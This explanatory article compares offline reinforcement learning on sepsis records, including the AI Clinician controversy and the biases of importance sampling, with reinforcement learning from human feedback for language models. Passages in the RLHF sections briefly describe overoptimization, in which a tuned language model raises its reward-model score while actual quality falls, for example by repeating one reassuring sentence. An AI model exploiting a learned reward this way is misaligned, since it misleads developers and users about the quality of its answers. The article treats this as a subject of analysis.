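# What disputes over machine-learned treatment policies teach about optimizing language models against learned rewards

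## How treatment policies and language models are trained from past data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, taking actions more often if they lead to high rewards and less often if they lead to low ones. Many of its successes came in games and simulated robotics, where a program can try millions of moves and a bad move does no harm. Some uses instead start from a record of what somebody else did. Since about 2017, medical researchers have run reinforcement learning on hospital records to look for treatment rules that improve on current practice. Most of that work concerns sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, also use reinforcement learning. They adjust a model so that its answers get high scores from a second network, which they have trained on people's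 judgements of earlier answers.

In both settings, a computer searches for the behaviour with the highest estimated value, and the estimates are based on data that another decision-maker produced. If the estimate for some behaviour is too high, the search is likely to settle on that behaviour. Clinicians and statisticians have argued for years about how badly this affected the sepsis work. How far their arguments apply to language models depends on how similar the two procedures are.

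### A patient with sepsis

Suppose a 66-year-old woman comes into intensive care with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. She has sepsis, which the World Health Organization describes as a life-threatening condition in which the immune system reacts to an infection so strongly that organs begin to fail. Her doctors give her intravenous fluids, mostly salt solution, to increase her blood volume. If her pressure stays low, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. The 2026 international guidelines recommend that order, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician. The doctors can track how ill she is with the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* explains that it grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, so the worst possible total is 24.

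Every few hours, the doctors must decide again how much fluid and vasopressor to give the patient, and when. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) framed these decisions as a reinforcement-learning problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, and their formulation is useful for introducing the basic terms.

The state is a summary of the patient at one moment. Gottesman and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour intervals and described the patient in each interval with 47 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the treatment for the next four hours. They allowed five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor (none, or one of four dose ranges taken from what doctors had prescribed), which makes 25 combinations. The problem does not include any other treatment the patient receives, such as antibiotics.

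The choice of available actions can change what the program recommends. In a separate test, Gottesman and colleagues let the program decide only whether to intubate (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians had. The program could identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only extra care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the list of actions, the excess disappeared.

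A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, a policy might assign a patient in a given state the second level of fluid and no vasopressor. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the recorded data, here the habits of the doctors who treated the patients. No one wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it from how often doctors chose each dose for patients who look similar in the records.

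The program is trained to maximize its total reward. In this set-up the reward is zero until the final interval, then plus 100 if the patient survives and minus 100 if she dies. Other researchers add smaller rewards at earlier intervals, for instance for a change in the SOFA score. The value of a state, or of an action taken in that state, is the total reward expected if doctors follow a given policy from then on. Most studies discount later rewards a little. With a discount factor of 0.95 per interval, a reward thirteen intervals away (the average length of a record in this group) counts for about 51% of its full amount. Since 21% of the patients died, the doctors' own policy has a value of roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30.

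To learn a better policy, the program works backwards from the endings. One standard method is Q-learning, which Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out in these terms. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s. For every recorded step, which leads from state s to a next state s′ with reward r, the program makes the correction

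Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α sets the size of the correction, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state. After many passes through the data, the survivals and deaths have spread back to the doses that came before them. The learned policy then picks, in each state, the action with the highest Q. When the program does all this from a fixed record, without trying anything new, researchers call it offline reinforcement learning.

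Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy if the data contain every action in every state infinitely often, and hospital records fall far short of that. The results can also depend heavily on how patients' measurements are grouped into states. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as one state. They then repeated the sorting from different random starting points, keeping the patients and the learning method the same throughout. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement fell to about 14%.

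In a game, researchers could test the new policy by playing it and counting the wins. A program that learns by trial and error also explores, for example by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one it rates highest. For the woman with pneumonia, that would mean a random dose of vasopressor. As Gottesman and colleagues put it, nobody wishes to experiment with patients' lives without some evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice. Medicine does explore through randomized trials, but *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) points out that trials have strict oversight and that outside one, a clinician may not prescribe a drug just to see whether it works. So researchers also try to judge the new policy from the old records. This is called off-policy evaluation. The usual tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded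 patients whose doctors chose what the new policy would have chosen.

Many of the records come from one public database, MIMIC. Most of the early sepsis work relied on the version described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016). That version covers 53,423 intensive-care stays by 38,597 adults at a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. It includes roughly hourly bedside measurements, laboratory tests, drugs given, clinicians' notes and dates of death, including deaths after discharge. Any researcher who completes a course on protecting human subjects and signs a data-use agreement can access it. Gottesman and colleagues drew 19,275 sepsis patients from it. A successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital.

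### From comparisons to a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it first on a very large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers that people have written. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into a reward.

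These terms apply to language models with little change. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the language model is the policy. The behaviour policy is whichever model wrote the responses that people compared.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

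To get from comparisons to scores, they needed an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives an 88% chance.

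The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the network to make the contractors' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

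The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every response's score would change nothing. A score of 3 has no meaning by itself, whereas a death in the MIMIC records means the same thing in any calculation. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes one scale of quality for everybody, but people judge differently. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with just under 70%. That accuracy is respectable given how often the contractors disagreed, but the predictions are still estimates of what a particular group of people would say.

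Next comes the optimization. The developer adjusts the language model to write responses that score well, but holds it near the model it started from, known as the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already has the objective in this form:

maximize: expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If the reference model would write a certain response once in 1,000 times and the tuned model writes it once in 10, the ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the responses that the tuned model writes. The penalty multiplies the logarithm by β, so at β = 0.1 it subtracts 0.46 points from the reward for the response in the example. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit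 overoptimization, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses falls.

In theory, this objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1, scoring two points more than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 7; with β = 0.5, the factor is about 55. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its score. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words, so in practice the penalty discourages strange responses without ruling them out.

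Developers can't list every possible response to do this calculation, so they approach the solution step by step. In proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, the current model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the current model's probabilities slightly towards the responses that scored well. The method worked by the standard they had set, since contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

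The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means harder optimization. Researchers commonly take the resulting KL divergence to be log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is not exact by constructing a case in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, while the formula grows without limit. Best-of-n is still a fair stand-in for KL-constrained reinforcement learning. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting and in the limit, the distribution of best-of-n responses comes close to the reinforcement learning solution.

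Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without an explicit reward model. It uses the ratio of new to old probabilities in place of the reward. DPO is now a standard alternative for open-weight models, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human preferences with an automatic checker that tests whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues regard such rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a checker does not measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

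### Where the two procedures match

Weisenthal writes the treatment problem and the chat problem as nearly the same equation. The goal is to choose the treatment with the highest expected benefit given the patient's characteristics, or the answer with the highest expected user satisfaction given the prompt. The penalty used in training language models also has a medical counterpart, since some researchers subtract a term for how far a proposed treatment policy departs from what clinicians usually do. Weisenthal cautions that the inputs, the actions and the quantity to maximize all differ, so a model that pleases users who ask about statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) has not necessarily learned who should take them.

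| | Treatment policy | Language model under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State | The patient's condition in a four-hour interval | The prompt |
| Action | A dose of fluid and of vasopressor | A whole response |
| Decisions before the reward | About 13 on average in the sepsis data | One |
| Behaviour policy | Clinicians, whose probabilities researchers must estimate | A model, whose probabilities its developer can compute exactly |
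| Reward | Usually an observed outcome, such as survival | A score from a reward model |
| What the data must teach | The value of actions, including untried ones | The reward itself |
| Testing something new | A clinical trial | Sampling new responses and paying people to compare them |

The record shows whether the woman with pneumonia leaves the hospital alive, but nobody can see how she would have fared on another dose. With a language model, by contrast, anyone can produce another response in seconds and read it, but how good it is remains uncertain. The long chain of treatment decisions adds a difficulty that single responses do not have. If she dies after thirteen intervals, the record does not show which of the thirteen doses, if any, was at fault.

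The difference in the row on probabilities affects evaluation. A developer can calculate a language model's probability for a response by multiplying its probabilities for the tokens. The clinicians' probabilities have to be estimated with a fitted model of clinicians, and Riachi and colleagues warn that errors in that model can bias the estimated value of the new policy. Developers can do the calculation for a language model only if they have access to the model that wrote the responses. PRISM, a public collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, contains answers from 21 models, and a researcher who uses it will not usually have the probabilities for all of them.

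Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop for testing something new, in which they can collect fresh comparisons of responses from the current best model, fit a new reward model to them, and train again. Weisenthal likens this to running randomized trials continually, which chatbot developers can do because the stakes are usually lower in a chat than in medical treatment. However, most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from earlier models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

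### Confounding and support

Confounding occurs when something influences both the action and the outcome, so that the link between them is not the action's effect. Doctors give sicker patients more aggressive treatment, and sicker patients die more often. A program that ignored severity could estimate that a lifesaving treatment increases deaths. Researchers can correct for severity as far as the records capture it, but not for something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never charted. No statistical test on the records can rule out such omissions. Weisenthal gives the example of a statin study that did not record patients' socioeconomic status. The estimated effect would be wrong, and the data alone would not reveal the error.

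A similar problem can arise with preferences, as in a pair of answers from PRISM that Liu and colleagues reproduce. A user asked who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that its information only went up to a certain date, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, longer and more carefully hedged. All three qualities came from GPT-4 being the more capable model. If most pairs in a dataset look like this one, a reward model can learn to reward length or hedging when people were rewarding accuracy. Unlike the statin researchers, a developer can separate these qualities by asking GPT-4 for a short, unhedged answer and having people compare again.

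Support, or coverage, is the range of situations and actions that appear in the data often enough to judge. The 19,275 sepsis patients, at thirteen intervals each, supply about 250,000 decisions. Gottesman and colleagues used 750 patient states in their tests of evaluation methods, and with 25 actions in each state there are 18,750 combinations. If doctors had spread their choices evenly, each combination would have some thirteen decisions. But doctors have little reason to give the highest dose of vasopressor and no fluid to someone whose blood pressure is nearly normal, so the records can contain almost no evidence of what happens when they do. The program still assigns that combination a value. Riachi and colleagues cite work showing that such methods tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and the maximum in the Q-learning formula then favours the actions whose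 values are too high.

A reward model has the same weakness. It learns from the kinds of answer that the earlier model wrote, and the optimizer then moves the language model towards other kinds. Liu and colleagues point out that an optimized model may favour outputs that were rare in or absent from the preference data, so good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee accurate scores for those outputs. If the contractors compared only ordinary paragraphs, they supplied no evidence about a response that repeats one reassuring sentence twenty times, but the reward model still scores it on the same scale as every other response.

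## The AI Clinician for sepsis and the dispute over it

A team led from Imperial College London designed the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor, for patients like the woman with pneumonia. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that the program's choices had, on average, a reliably higher value than those of human clinicians. Less than four months later, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that the method could not support such a claim. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered each criticism in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defending most of their choices and conceding a few points.

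### How the program learned its policy

The developers started from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III. For each patient they collected 48 variables, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. Like Gottesman and colleagues, they used four-hour blocks and 25 combinations of doses. If a block contained several readings of heart rate or blood pressure, they averaged them. For treatment, they recorded the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each block.

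A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into 750 states, and the developers added two end states, death and discharge. They left out patients whose doctors seemed to have stopped active treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. The reward was again plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and minus 100 if not. They set the discount factor at 0.99 per block, so late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones.

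Next they built a model of how patients change. For every state and dose, they counted which states patients were in four hours later. If doctors had given a certain dose 40 times to patients in state 12, and ten of those patients were next in state 80, the model gives that transition a probability of 25%. The developers discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the program from recommending treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

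With this model in hand, the program could use policy iteration. It starts from a random policy and works out the value of each state under that policy:

V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here a is the dose that the current policy picks in state s, T is the probability, estimated from counts, of moving to state s′, R is the reward for arriving there, and the sum runs over all next states. The program then switches to the dose with the highest value in every state, recomputes the values, and repeats both steps until no switch improves them.

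The developers ran this procedure 500 times, each time on a different random selection of 80% of the MIMIC-III patients. They scored each policy on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling, which rescales the importance weights to make the estimate steadier. The AI policy names a single dose for each state, so one disagreement with the doctors would have reduced a patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, they scored a softened version that picks the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound.

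They then tested the policy on patients from other hospitals. The eRI database, which belongs to the equipment maker Philips, supplied 79,073 sepsis admissions at 128 American hospitals. It has no data on 90-day survival, so they used deaths in hospital instead.

### Less fluid and more vasopressor

For the eRI patients, the developers estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Ignoring the discount, 56.9 corresponds to about 22 deaths per 100 patients and 84.5 to about 8. That would be an extraordinary improvement. Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts to find new treatments that reduce deaths from sepsis had failed over the previous 10 to 15 years.

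On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The eRI patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have been on them 30% of the time under the program's advice, mostly at low doses.

The developers also compared the doses patients received with those the program would have recommended. Death rates were lowest where the two agreed and rose as the gap widened. This pattern could reflect severity of illness rather than the quality of the advice. As Jeter and colleagues pointed out, a patient who received 800 ml more than the program recommended may have been sicker from the start. The comparison also used each patient's average gap, as the reply noted, so someone who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match.

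### Why a policy of no treatment scored so well

The most damaging evidence came from a chart in the 2018 paper itself. For comparison, the developers had scored a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluid or vasopressors. It scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 runs. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this "does not pass the smell test" and concluded that something was wrong with the patient model or the scoring, because patients whose blood pressure is collapsing do not generally do better without treatment.

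They put much of the blame on importance sampling. Some patients die whatever their doctors do, and each of those deaths lowers the clinicians' score. If the AI policy would have chosen different doses for such a patient, the case gets almost no weight in the AI's score. The AI policy could therefore score higher than the clinicians without being any better at treating the hard cases.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug policy's score is an artefact, because the method discards every patient who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy can't have benefited in the same way, because it would then have recommended no drugs to most patients, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors use. They added that importance sampling provides little information wherever two policies disagree, whichever is right.

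This refutes the idea that the AI policy amounts to doing nothing, but it does not show that the policy's score of 84.5 is reliable. The developers acknowledge that the method used to calculate that score can give a high score to a policy no doctor would follow. The clinicians' score covers all their patients, while the AI's depends mainly on patients whose doctors chose similar doses. Komorowski and colleagues saw no indication that these patients were less ill, but they did not compare them with the rest.

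Part of the charge is mistaken, though. Jeter and colleagues wrote as if importance sampling had guided the training, so that the program learned to avoid certain treatments so deaths would not count against it. The developers actually trained the program by policy iteration, which counts every recorded death, and used importance sampling afterwards to choose among 500 finished policies. It could still do harm at that stage, because a policy can rank first partly by luck. Testing on new patients reduces the role of luck, but it can't remove a bias in the scoring method, because the same method scores the new data.

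The ranking also depended on how the developers modelled the doctors. In one check they kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour policy in 500 ways. The AI's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these estimates, so in about a third the AI's advantage was unclear.

### Blood pressure and survival

Vasopressors act almost at once, and a patient's blood pressure can fall and recover within an hour or two. Doctors commonly try to keep the mean arterial pressure, an average over the heartbeat, at 65 mmHg or above. Suppose a patient's hourly readings are 75, 50, 70 and 80, the doctor started a vasopressor at the second reading, and the patient did well. The average for the block is about 69, so the program's data show a patient with acceptable pressure who received a vasopressor and did well. Jeter and colleagues warned that the program could learn from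 such data to give the drug to people who do not need it.

In their reply, the developers conceded that four-hour blocks are "quite coarse". They chose that length as a compromise between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes, and said later versions might use shorter blocks. They responded to the concern about unneeded vasopressors by pointing out that experts disagree about when to start the drugs, and admitted that this first model could have learnt some incorrect decisions.

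A related weakness is that the model chooses a dose from the current state alone, regardless of what happened in earlier blocks. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, observed that it could therefore recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, which doctors usually avoid. As an example of missing information, they noted that hospital systems do not record the fluid a patient loses through, say, sweat, so the program might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

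The two sides disagreed most deeply about the reward. Doctors give these drugs to correct low blood pressure over the next few hours, and the drugs do not treat the infection. The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival, not on blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues thought this prevented it from learning the basic link between falling blood pressure and the need for treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues defended the choice on medical grounds. Earlier randomized trials had found no difference in deaths between higher and lower blood-pressure targets. Other treatments had improved short-term measures, such as urine output or oxygen levels, but worsened survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". In reinforcement learning, blood pressure would be a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the outcome people care about.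 A program that maximized it might keep the reading up by giving large amounts of fluid, even if this harmed the patient's organs.

This argument about the goal is convincing, but it leaves a practical difficulty. The training data contained only 2,635 deaths, and from these the program had to work out which of many earlier doses had mattered. Adding a smaller reward for keeping blood pressure out of a dangerous range could help it learn, even if survival remained the main aim. The developers later tried something similar.

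### The attempt to re-create it

Jeter and colleagues had asked for the program's code in October 2018 and received a link to it in February 2019. In the meantime they built their own version. They used one-hour time blocks and selected 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, so that every patient clearly needed treatment. About 40% of these patients died. Their best AI policy had an estimated value of 40, which they translated into a death rate of roughly 30%.

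They then looked at what the policy would do for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a small part of their data. The critics had included only patients who had received both drugs, which removed one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. Komorowski and colleagues also said the critics had cherry-picked the patient. The doctors in that case had themselves tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests they had some reason the record does not show.

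The objections are fair, and the case provides little evidence about how the AI Clinician itself would behave. But it illustrates the critics' complaint about evaluation, because a policy trained in much the same way had a high estimated value despite giving advice that most doctors would question.

In support of their model, the developers reported that doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 patient states. This supports their statement that its recommendations come from real practice, although in the other 237 states doctors had chosen the recommended dose at most 5% of the time.

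The other figure concerns the transition probabilities, which the developers estimated by counting how patients moved between states. Jeter and colleagues said nobody had shown that these probabilities fit the data. The developers simulated 2.5 million patients treated under the clinicians' policy and got a death rate of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. A model built from these counts will reproduce the overall death rate almost automatically, because the counts include the deaths. The match shows that the developers assembled the model correctly, but not what would happen to patients on the AI's doses.

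The developers were clearly right on some lesser points. Jeter and colleagues had calculated from the published patient numbers that 83.5% of the eRI patients had sepsis, and called the figure absurd. But they had left out more than 900,000 patients who did not meet the definition. With them included, the rate is about 10.4%.

Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. This addresses the fear that hospitals might soon rely on it, and the 2018 paper had already called for clinical trials. But the paper had also stated that the program's choices were better on average than the doctors', and that claim needs evidence even if the program is only a proof of concept.

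### Later safety and bedside studies

Several of the original developers later examined whether the program gives dangerous advice. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards with the help of expert clinicians. One was giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, as the re-created policy had done. Another was giving the highest vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The other two were withholding fluid from a patient who probably needed it and giving more to a patient who already had too much.

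They then added a 30-point penalty for any decision that met one of these descriptions and retrained the program, so the new reward included the kind of short-term signals Jeter and colleagues had wanted. Human clinicians had made one of the four unsafe choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original program did so at 20,079 and the retrained one at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

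The improvement is modest, and the comparison with doctors is hard to interpret. In more than half of the cases where pressure was below 55, the doctors had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid. These decisions were more common with patients who were otherwise fairly well, so some may have been sensible. Festor and colleagues also acknowledged that the data would still contain dying patients whose low pressure doctors had deliberately left untreated, despite efforts to exclude them. These cases make the doctors look less safe and distort what the program learns.

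The study also reported new off-policy values of 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. These values are not believable as forecasts of survival. On the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that almost all patients survived and 0 that half of them died, but in the 2018 MIMIC-III data about 19% had died within 90 days.

A doctor who recognizes bad advice can refuse it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated sepsis patients, and the computer's advice was unsafe for two of them. The doctors said they would stop the unsafe advice 83% of the time, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of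 the safe advice.

The researchers wrote all of that advice themselves rather than taking it from the AI Clinician. They made the unsafe doses extreme, and acknowledged that this could make doctors look better at catching errors than they are. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether doctors would catch advice that is slightly wrong for a particular patient, which is the kind of error that hidden differences in severity would be likely to produce.

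### Trials of earlier vasopressors

Meanwhile, other researchers ran randomized trials of the general strategy that the AI Clinician tends to recommend. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports the CLOVERS trial, which enrolled patients at 60 American centres if their blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. For the next 24 hours, one group received vasopressors early and little further fluid, while the other received more fluid first. The monitoring board stopped the trial early because it saw no difference between the groups and little prospect of finding one.

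The ARISE FLUIDS trial addressed nearly the same question at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports how many days the patients spent alive and out of hospital over three months.

| Early vasopressors vs more fluid | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomized | 1,563 | 1,000 |
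| Median fluid over 24 hours | 1,267 ml vs 3,400 ml | 1,140 ml vs 2,248 ml |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 59% vs 37% | 86.5% vs 67.6% |
| Main result at 90 days | 14.0% vs 14.9% died before returning home | 76 vs 76 median days alive and out of hospital |

Early vasopressors had one advantage in ARISE FLUIDS, which was that fewer patients developed fluid on the lungs (0.6% against 5.0% with more fluid). However, more patients in the early-vasopressor group died within 28 days (12.9% against 10.0%), according to The SGEM (2026), an emergency-medicine review site. Peake and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of seven days alive and out of hospital, and it was too small to show whether the difference in deaths was real.

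The AI Clinician's estimated advantage was equivalent to about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. In CLOVERS, the confidence interval for the effect of early vasopressors ran from 4.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 2.6 more. The patients and the measures of death differ, which limits the comparison, but a general move towards less fluid and more vasopressor is unlikely to explain much of the estimated advantage.

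The trials also cast some doubt on how the AI Clinician came to prefer less fluid. Earlier observational studies had suggested that restricting fluid was better, but Shapiro and colleagues say such studies are biased because sicker patients tend to get more fluid. The AI Clinician learned from the same kind of records. This bias can't easily explain its preference for vasopressors, however, because sicker patients get more of those too, which should have made the drugs look worse.

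An individualized rule could still save lives where a fixed strategy does not. Suppose early vasopressors prevent five deaths per 100 in one half of patients and cause five per 100 in the other half. A trial that gives them to everybody in one arm would find no average effect. A rule that gives the drugs early only to the half that benefits would prevent deaths. The AI Clinician is meant to make such distinctions, and it reassesses the dose every four hours. It also covers patients with milder sepsis, whom neither trial enrolled.

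There are hints that such differences exist. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* reanalyzes 196 CLOVERS patients whose kidneys were already failing. Of those on restricted fluid, 21.7% died before returning home, compared with 39.4% of those on more fluid. Subtracting these patients from the trial totals gives a slightly lower death rate with more fluid among everyone else (11.1%, compared with 12.9% on restricted fluid). The researchers compared the kidney patients after the trial had ended, and chance produces striking differences in some subgroups of almost any large trial.

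*What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* describes a similar re-analysis of two earlier trials of a sepsis protocol that adjusts treatment to meet set targets. A statistical model ranked the patients by how much they seemed likely to benefit from the protocol. Among the fifth predicted to benefit least, 31% died under the protocol and 23% under usual care. Among the fifth predicted to benefit most, 21% died under the protocol and 31% under usual care. These results also need confirmation in new patients, and even if they hold up, they do not show that the AI Clinician can identify the right patients for early vasopressors.

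To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to doctors who see the program's advice or to doctors who do not. The Imperial team planned to work up to such a trial in stages. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the program would first run in "shadow mode" in two English hospital trusts, with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next stage, which would run the program at the bedside in four London intensive-care units, with 64 participants, to check that a large randomized trial was feasible. As of June 2026, the ClinicalTrials.gov record for *AI Clinician XP2* had not changed since February 2023 and listed the study's status as unknown.

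## Why giving no treatment scored best in tests on sepsis records

Like the AI Clinician's developers, Gottesman and colleagues saw a policy of giving no drugs outscore real doctors. When they compared several policies on their own sepsis patients, one standard method of off-policy evaluation ranked never treating first, ahead of even the policy their program had learned. That ranking is an artefact, and a small invented example can reproduce it.

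### How importance sampling works

Suppose researchers have the records of N patients and want to know how such patients would do, on average, under a new policy. Importance sampling keeps each patient's actual reward but changes how much the patient counts:

estimated value = (1/N) Σ w R

Here R is a patient's total reward, w is the patient's weight, and the sum runs over all N patients. The weight is a product with one factor for each time interval:

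w = Π [ π(a | s) / b(a | s) ]

In each factor, a is the dose the patient received and s is the patient's state at the time. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose that dose in that state, and the bottom is the probability that the clinicians would. If the new policy would choose the dose 60% of the time and clinicians 30% of the time, the factor is 2. Two intervals like that make the patient count four times as much. If the new policy would never have chosen one of the doses, the product is zero and the patient no longer counts.

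This gives the right answer on average, but only under demanding conditions. The state must include whatever influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, and the probabilities assigned to those choices must be correct. Doctors must also have chosen, at least occasionally, every dose the new policy would choose.

The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

weighted estimate = Σ w R / Σ w

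This is an ordinary weighted average, so it can't fall outside the range of real patients' rewards. It varies less than the first version but is somewhat biased in small samples.

A few patients can still dominate the result. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the standard formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

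A hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one patient has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 4.

### A worked example with one decision

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have mild illness, and 5% of them die with or without treatment. The other half are severely ill, and 40% of them die with treatment and 60% without it. Doctors treat 20% of the mild patients and 95% of the severe ones.

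| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients (deaths) | 100 (5) | 475 (190) | 575 (195) |
| Untreated patients (deaths) | 400 (20) | 25 (15) | 425 (35) |
| Total (deaths) | 500 (25) | 500 (205) | 1,000 (230) |

The death rate in practice is 23%. If doctors treated nobody, 5% of the mild patients and 60% of the severe ones would die, or 32.5% overall.

Now suppose the researchers' description of the state leaves out severity. They see only that doctors withheld treatment 42.5% of the time. To evaluate "never treat", they give each untreated patient a weight of 1/0.425, or about 2.35, and each treated patient a weight of zero. The estimated death rate is 35/425, or 8.2%. A policy that would raise deaths by about two-fifths appears to cut them by nearly two-thirds, because 400 of the 425 untreated patients were mildly ill.

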